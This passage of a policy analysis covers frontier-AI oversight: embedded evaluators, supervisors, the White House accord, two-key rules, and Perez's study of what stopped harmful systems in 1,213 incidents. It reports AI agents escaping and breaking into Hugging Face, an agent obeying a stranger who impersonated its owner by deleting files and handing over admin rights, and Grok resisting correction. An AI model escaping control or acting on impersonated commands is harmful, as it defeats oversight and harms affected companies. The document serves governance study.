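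METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But METR thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic had trained them well or guarded them closely. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

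The last finding is a strong argument for giving evaluators confidential access, since someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic also matters. If a model is safe only because it is weak, a stronger successor may not be safe, so the laboratory in the example could not reuse its 2027 assessment for the model it starts training in March 2028.

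Some of Anthropic's own staff are at least as worried. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress-testing, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

METR's review also shows that legislators would have to decide who bears the burden of proof before giving anyone the power to block training. METR's findings would probably not be enough to stop a model if officials had to prove it was dangerous, but Anthropic would probably have failed if it had been required to prove its model was safe. A reasonable compromise would let a company continue while evaluators agree that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. After that, when its mistakes could do the most harm, the company would bear the burden of proof and need much better evidence of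 alignment.

### Evaluators and supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing before his November essay, think the comparison makes his plan look stronger than it is. An evaluator with a desk and a right to publish lacks three things that a bank supervisor has: pay that does not depend on the bank's goodwill, a known series of steps for escalating a concern, and, ultimately, the power to freeze a product or block a dividend.

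Supervisors would replace evaluators. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so no laboratory would pay its own supervisor directly. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could stop training runs above a certain size, the release of models above a certain capability, and the operation of agents outside a sandbox.

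Even this power might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The agents escaped without OpenAI deciding to release them. To prevent the break-in, a supervisor would have needed to stop OpenAI from resuming hacking tests on July 7, two days after staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. The list would therefore have to include restarting a test after agents have crossed a security boundary. Escalation would also have to be quick. If the manager and the board each had 24 hours to reply, the concern would have reached the independent body just as the tests resumed. The paper allows for this by suggesting a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend.

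Factors other than money could also compromise supervisors' independence. They would rely on the laboratory to explain what they were looking at, and many people with the right skills have worked for a laboratory or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest fixed terms and a waiting period before a supervisor may work for the company. They also point out that supervisors might not use the powers they have. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

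Amodei's November outline addresses part of their criticism because it would let testers block a training run. Letting the embedded evaluators ask those testers for an immediate stop would help, because the evaluators are best placed to see a problem but would otherwise still have no power to act on it.

### What companies have promised so far

On September 29, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a one-page accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

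1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

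The second and fourth layers could have been useful at OpenAI. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other companies, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Under the accord, such warnings should reach directors who do not run the company. But the company chooses its outside auditor, who only assesses the controls.

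| Proposal | Legal force | What outsiders do | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September plan, first step | Voluntary | Watch from inside and report | Nothing |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Audit each company's controls | Nothing |
| Amodei's November outline | Federal law | Test models and watch from inside | Training and release |
| *Who Can Say No?* | A contract, later a law | Supervise from inside | Large training runs, releases, and agents outside a sandbox |

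Basu describes the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Amodei told reporters the accord was only a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". But Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, speaking the same day, preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

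The FRONTIER Act would go further than the accord by making independent audits compulsory. It would also require incident reports, which state laws now require only in narrow cases. Compulsory audits would give officials and boards better evidence, but somebody would still need the authority to act on it. An annual audit would also come too late if an agent escaped between audits.

Companies also have their own safety frameworks, like those the EU's Code of Practice requires. These frameworks help a company decide whether to train or release a model, but they are less useful when a model that passed its checks begins to misbehave and the person on call has to decide whether to switch it off.

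Microsoft's draft code of conduct forbids its models from ever resisting correction or shutdown, and Anthropic's published rules for Claude are similar. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve, but ask who has the power to shut a model down and who is accountable if that power isn't used. As of October, they could find no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Of the companies' internal rules, OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts comes closest to an answer.

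Perez similarly criticizes the plans to slow development for addressing how fast companies build new models but not who may stop one that is already running. A 90-day wait before a model helps with research would not prevent it from breaking into another company's systems on the first day of testing.

### Two keys for systems too fast to supervise

An AI agent can act too fast for even a good supervisor to step in soon enough. If an agent takes 20 actions a second and a person needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and press a button, the agent will have taken 600 more actions by then. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that letting such a system run means giving up control of it. They would treat the decision to run it as irreversible, to be "taken with two keys, before the line, or not at all".

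A two-key rule requires two people to approve something separately, as when two officers must each turn a key to launch a missile. Suppose the laboratory in the example wants to let its new model repair faults across the laboratory's network without asking anyone. Its head of security and the outside supervisor would both have to approve before the model started.

The rule slows the one decision that people can still make carefully. It would be much less useful if both keyholders worked for the same manager, or if they approved so many requests that they stopped reading them. It does nothing once the system is running, so the laboratory would still need automatic limits, such as one that cuts the model's network access if it tries to create an administrator account. The paper assumes that engineers can provide these limits.

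### Who gains from the rules

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture". He meant that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Terry (2026) also reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

There is good reason for suspicion, because complying with rules has fixed costs that large companies can bear more easily. If evaluators, audits and secure facilities cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would protect most start-ups. But a small company would face the full cost just as it became good enough to compete with Anthropic.

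Large companies are also closer to the people who write the rules. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in the same week in June that Altman met congressional leaders. In August, the White House agreed with the largest companies on a voluntary framework for testing frontier models and kept the details private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it.

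Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of what Amodei says about the danger of a commercial race, but objects that his company, Anthropic, was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Those shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November proposals. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the plan to do Anthropic much harm.

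Some parts of the plan fit the charge badly. A delay would hurt the leader most, because it has the best model to help build the next one, and its American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, whereas a company seeking protection from regulation would usually prefer a single weak federal rule. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. Rivals might do that to keep newcomers out or because they are frightened.

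Legislators can write rules that would be sensible even if the companies' motives were bad. They can keep the laboratories out of the choice of evaluators, publish the standards, and charge each company for supervision in proportion to its size. Smaller developers could also share a team of evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect such measures to reduce smaller developers' disadvantage but not remove it.

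### Competition between countries

A company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American laboratories stopped all work during each 90-day wait and Chinese laboratories kept going, two to four waits would use up that lead. The lead would actually shrink more slowly, because American laboratories could keep working with their older models. But a government that regards the lead as vital might abandon the rule after the second wait.

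Amodei proposes combining slower development with strict export controls on chips, so that China falls behind too. He also supports talks with China and welcomes a hotline that the two governments have set up for reporting incidents. The hotline is a modest start, but it would be useful if one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers and its government had to explain quickly that this was not an attack.

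An agreement to slow down would be harder, because each side would need to know that the other was complying. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 arrangement under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. Inspectors can count missiles, and they could find a large data centre, but from the outside they could not tell whether it was being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell, though neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators read its laboratories' records. Evaluators from a third country might be more acceptable.

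In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on November 30, Andy Burnham called on countries to begin by agreeing that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

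The compact could make it easier for governments to compare what their laboratories disclose, and harder for any of them to treat a loss of control as a private matter. It has no agreed text yet, so it is unclear whether it will give evaluators any access. Burnham has indicated that these principles should precede a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September. But Britain can require embedded evaluators at laboratories on its own territory, including Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, without waiting for the G20.

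## What stopped harmful AI systems in 1,213 recorded incidents

Perez appears to be the first to have counted what stops harmful AI systems in practice, and proposals for kill switches, evaluators and new crimes all depend on this. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. In about 80% of the incidents he analysed, nothing stopped the system.

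### How the study worked

Perez began with the 1,480 incidents in the database in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded the other 1,400. For each incident, they read the database's summary and up to eight news reports. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. For these, the models recorded what stopped the system and whether stopping it would have been feasible.

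Where the models disagreed, Perez decided some cases himself and settled others with six fixed rules. In the remaining cases he chose the answer less helpful to his argument. For example, if only one model had found a stop, he counted the incident as a stop. He registered this procedure before applying it to all the incidents, although he had already previewed 200 of them and seen where the models disagreed.

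| What stopped the system | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | A Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Florida in 2016 and killed its driver |
| A private organisation's decision | 76 | Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 | California suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless tests in 2021 |
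| A court order | 41 | A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022 |
| A platform or cloud company | 34 | Hypothetical: a hosting company closes a deepfake app's account |
| An automatic cutoff within the system | 32 | A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022 |

Only 32 of the 241 stops came from the kind of device people picture when they hear "kill switch". Criminal law accounted for at most 28, the number of court orders that Perez attributes to criminal, constitutional, administrative and human-rights law combined. The other 13 court orders rested on private law. These figures support the control-first view, though fear of prosecution may have led some companies to withdraw their systems.

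It is sometimes hard to see why Perez counts one response as a stop and not another. Uber suspended its driverless tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and he counts this as a stop. But he doesn't count a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots a few days after one ran over a small child, because he considers the harm already complete, although the harm to the pedestrian was also complete when Uber suspended its tests.

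### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, a way to stop it was available but nobody used it. OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests in July 2026 would be a later example. In the other 632 incidents, stopping the system was possible in principle, but no usable way to do it existed. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126.

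The mall robot lacked the technology to detect the child in time. Perez's example of a lack of authority is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists and litigants documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it.

COMPAS also shows that the classification can be debatable. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to keep using the software at sentencing, with warnings about its limits. The court arguably had the authority to stop its use in Wisconsin, which would mean that a stop was available but nobody used it. Similarly, a company can nearly always switch off its own system, but if no law requires it to, one coder may call the stop available and another may call it absent.

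### Agents are different

The missing element was usually technical when the system was an agent, which in this study includes driverless cars and patrolling robots.

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| All other systems | 501 | 96 | 84% |

The pattern was similar for physical harm, where authority was missing in 13 cases and technology was missing in 51. Perez had not planned either comparison in advance and calls both exploratory.

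"Technology missing" can include failures other than the lack of an off switch. In Perez's two main examples, the Tesla and the mall robot, the machine failed to notice a danger in time. Better sensors might have prevented those accidents, but they would not help a company halt a software agent that is misusing passwords. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that the strongest systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them.

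Perez's figures also suggest that unused stops were a bigger problem for agents than missing ones. Of 120 incidents involving agents, 38 ended in a stop. Another 35 lacked a usable stop, so the remaining 47 must have had one that nobody used. The true number may be lower, because Perez put many of the disputed cases in this group. But if 47 is roughly right, requiring companies to build a stop would have dealt with fewer than half of the 82 incidents that were not stopped.

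Agents were still stopped more often than other systems, in 32% of incidents compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for simpler tools. Perez cannot tell whether this is because agents are more dangerous or because people are warier of them. Permits may also play a part, since a regulator can suspend a driverless car's permission to use the road.

Only two incidents involved a system that seemed to resist being stopped. One was the Cruise robotaxi, an odd case because Perez also counts it as an automatic cutoff. The other was the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept bringing up South African politics in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is good evidence of an agent scheming to stay on. The data end too early to include the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

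### How reliable the figures are

In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system. Because the answer was usually "nothing", two coders guessing in the same proportions would have agreed about 63% of the time. The models' agreement was therefore slightly less than half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. On whether a stop was feasible, they agreed in 60% of incidents, which was about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

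The two models also sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five. He had deliberately picked hard cases, so the error rate across the whole set is probably lower.

The finding that most incidents ended without a stop is robust. Both models gave the same answers for 677 incidents, 83% of which had no stop. If Perez had resolved the disputed cases the other way, the overall share without a stop would have risen from 80% to about 86%.

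The finding that authority was usually missing is much weaker, because it depends on how Perez treated deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms. His rules automatically classed these incidents as lacking legal authority. He reasoned that victims mainly needed a law requiring platforms to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. But he also accepts in those rules that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, which is a technical problem.

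Perez tested this by reversing the 78 cases in which he had used the rule to settle a disagreement. The share of cases lacking authority fell from 80% to 77% if he treated the stop as available but unused, and to 68% if he treated the gap as technical. This test is too mild, because the models had already applied the rule in many cases on which they agreed. Claude mentioned it in its reasons for 331 of the 506 cases classed as lacking authority. Excluding those 331 leaves 175 of 301 cases lacking authority, or 58%. If all 331 were counted as technical gaps instead, the share would be only 28%. Claude might have classed some of them the same way without the rule, but the 80% figure depends too heavily on it to support the claim that stopping AI is mainly a legal problem.

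Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the database relies on public media reports and so probably misses many incidents. These omissions matter most for automatic cutoffs. If a cutoff worked 950 times and failed 50 times, and journalists reported only the failures, the database would contain 50 incidents in which nothing stopped the system and none of the successes. The 32 recorded cutoffs are therefore poor evidence of how well cutoffs work.

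### Two comparable studies

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Perez yet. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the reported responses to 9,705 incident entries from three databases, including the one Perez used. They found some response in 71% of entries. This is compatible with Perez's result, because organisations often respond to an incident without stopping the system. The 71% includes apologies, promises and investigations, and the researchers did not check whether organisations did what they announced.

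They also warn that lawsuits and official orders usually become public, while engineers' repairs often stay inside the company. If so, Perez's data may overstate the role of courts and regulators compared with that of engineers.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns to make organisations abandon harmful systems, 24 of which succeeded. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so 60% is not a typical success rate, but the cases show how long it can take to stop a system. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received, and nobody in the state government could explain to one of them why. The state abandoned it after three years of pressure from patients, lawyers and journalists, and a ruling by a state court. Other organisations dropped a system within hours of discovering harm.

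A power to stop a system is therefore of limited use if the people the system is hurting must first spend years gathering evidence. Johnson and colleagues found that the organisations in charge sometimes ignored or discredited their critics, which made the wait longer.

### What forty sets of rules require

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and the older South Korean law cover a system that is already running. The other four cover a service or a particular customer's use. Under California's law, for example, a developer who learns that a customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated must revoke that customer's licence within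 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

The figure of seven out of forty understates how much the law covers. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and at least ten others are voluntary, so they cannot contain a binding requirement. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving. California's suspension of Pony.ai's permit shows that those laws can stop AI systems.

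The gaps he identifies are still serious. He lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs its software, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. No law in the survey covers the last four, and none requires a halt at several places at once. Most of the laws also let the company decide whether the danger justifies a stop, or let officials act only after a breach or an incident.

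The chatbot laws are a good example of a missing requirement to stop. They require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires the chatbot to end the conversation. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not pass, would have required a chatbot to stop replying after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange.

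### Perez's proposals

Perez wants to require every company that controls one of these places to maintain a way to stop the agent there and to use it when ordered. All the companies involved would have to agree on a binding plan for stopping an agent before it goes into service. He cites the Conficker computer worm of 2008 as a warning against relying on goodwill. The companies that worked together to contain it could not compel anyone to help, because the others could leave.

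The plan would also have to specify how the companies verify a stop command. In one case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges. The system that checks a command should therefore be separate from the agent.

He would also let a public agency order cloud companies, model hosts and the services that connect agents to their tools to interrupt a specific activity that threatens serious and imminent harm. The order would have to give reasons, limit the disruption to other customers, expire after a short time unless renewed, and set the conditions for restarting. Companies could ask for a prompt review. Unlike H.R. 9917, the American kill-switch bill, this power would cover companies that only rent out computers.

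Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer has to report a serious incident to the developer first and then to the authority. To give officials better evidence, Perez would have deployers report to both at the same time. If a deployer provided credible evidence, the authority would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models and challenge a company's findings, instead of depending on the company to invite them.

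His last group of proposals is for cases where a stop fails. Equipment controlled by an agent would need a manual stop that anyone present could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without the AI, and keep offline copies of essential records. The law would also require a delay before some actions became irreversible. In the Larkfield example, the haulier could have imposed a one-hour delay on any change that displaced refrigerated goods, which would have given staff a chance to save the vaccines even if nobody could stop the agent. Perez would require delays only where the potential harm justifies the wait, because a delay can itself be dangerous.

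These proposals address missing authority and missing technology better than the third problem in Perez's data, which is that people had a way to stop a system but did not use it. A deadline for officials to respond to evidence would help, but managers may still keep a profitable agent running after a warning. Perez proposes no new crime and does not specify penalties for companies that neglect these duties, so legislators would still have to decide what should happen to a manager who knew of the danger and could have stopped the system but did nothing.
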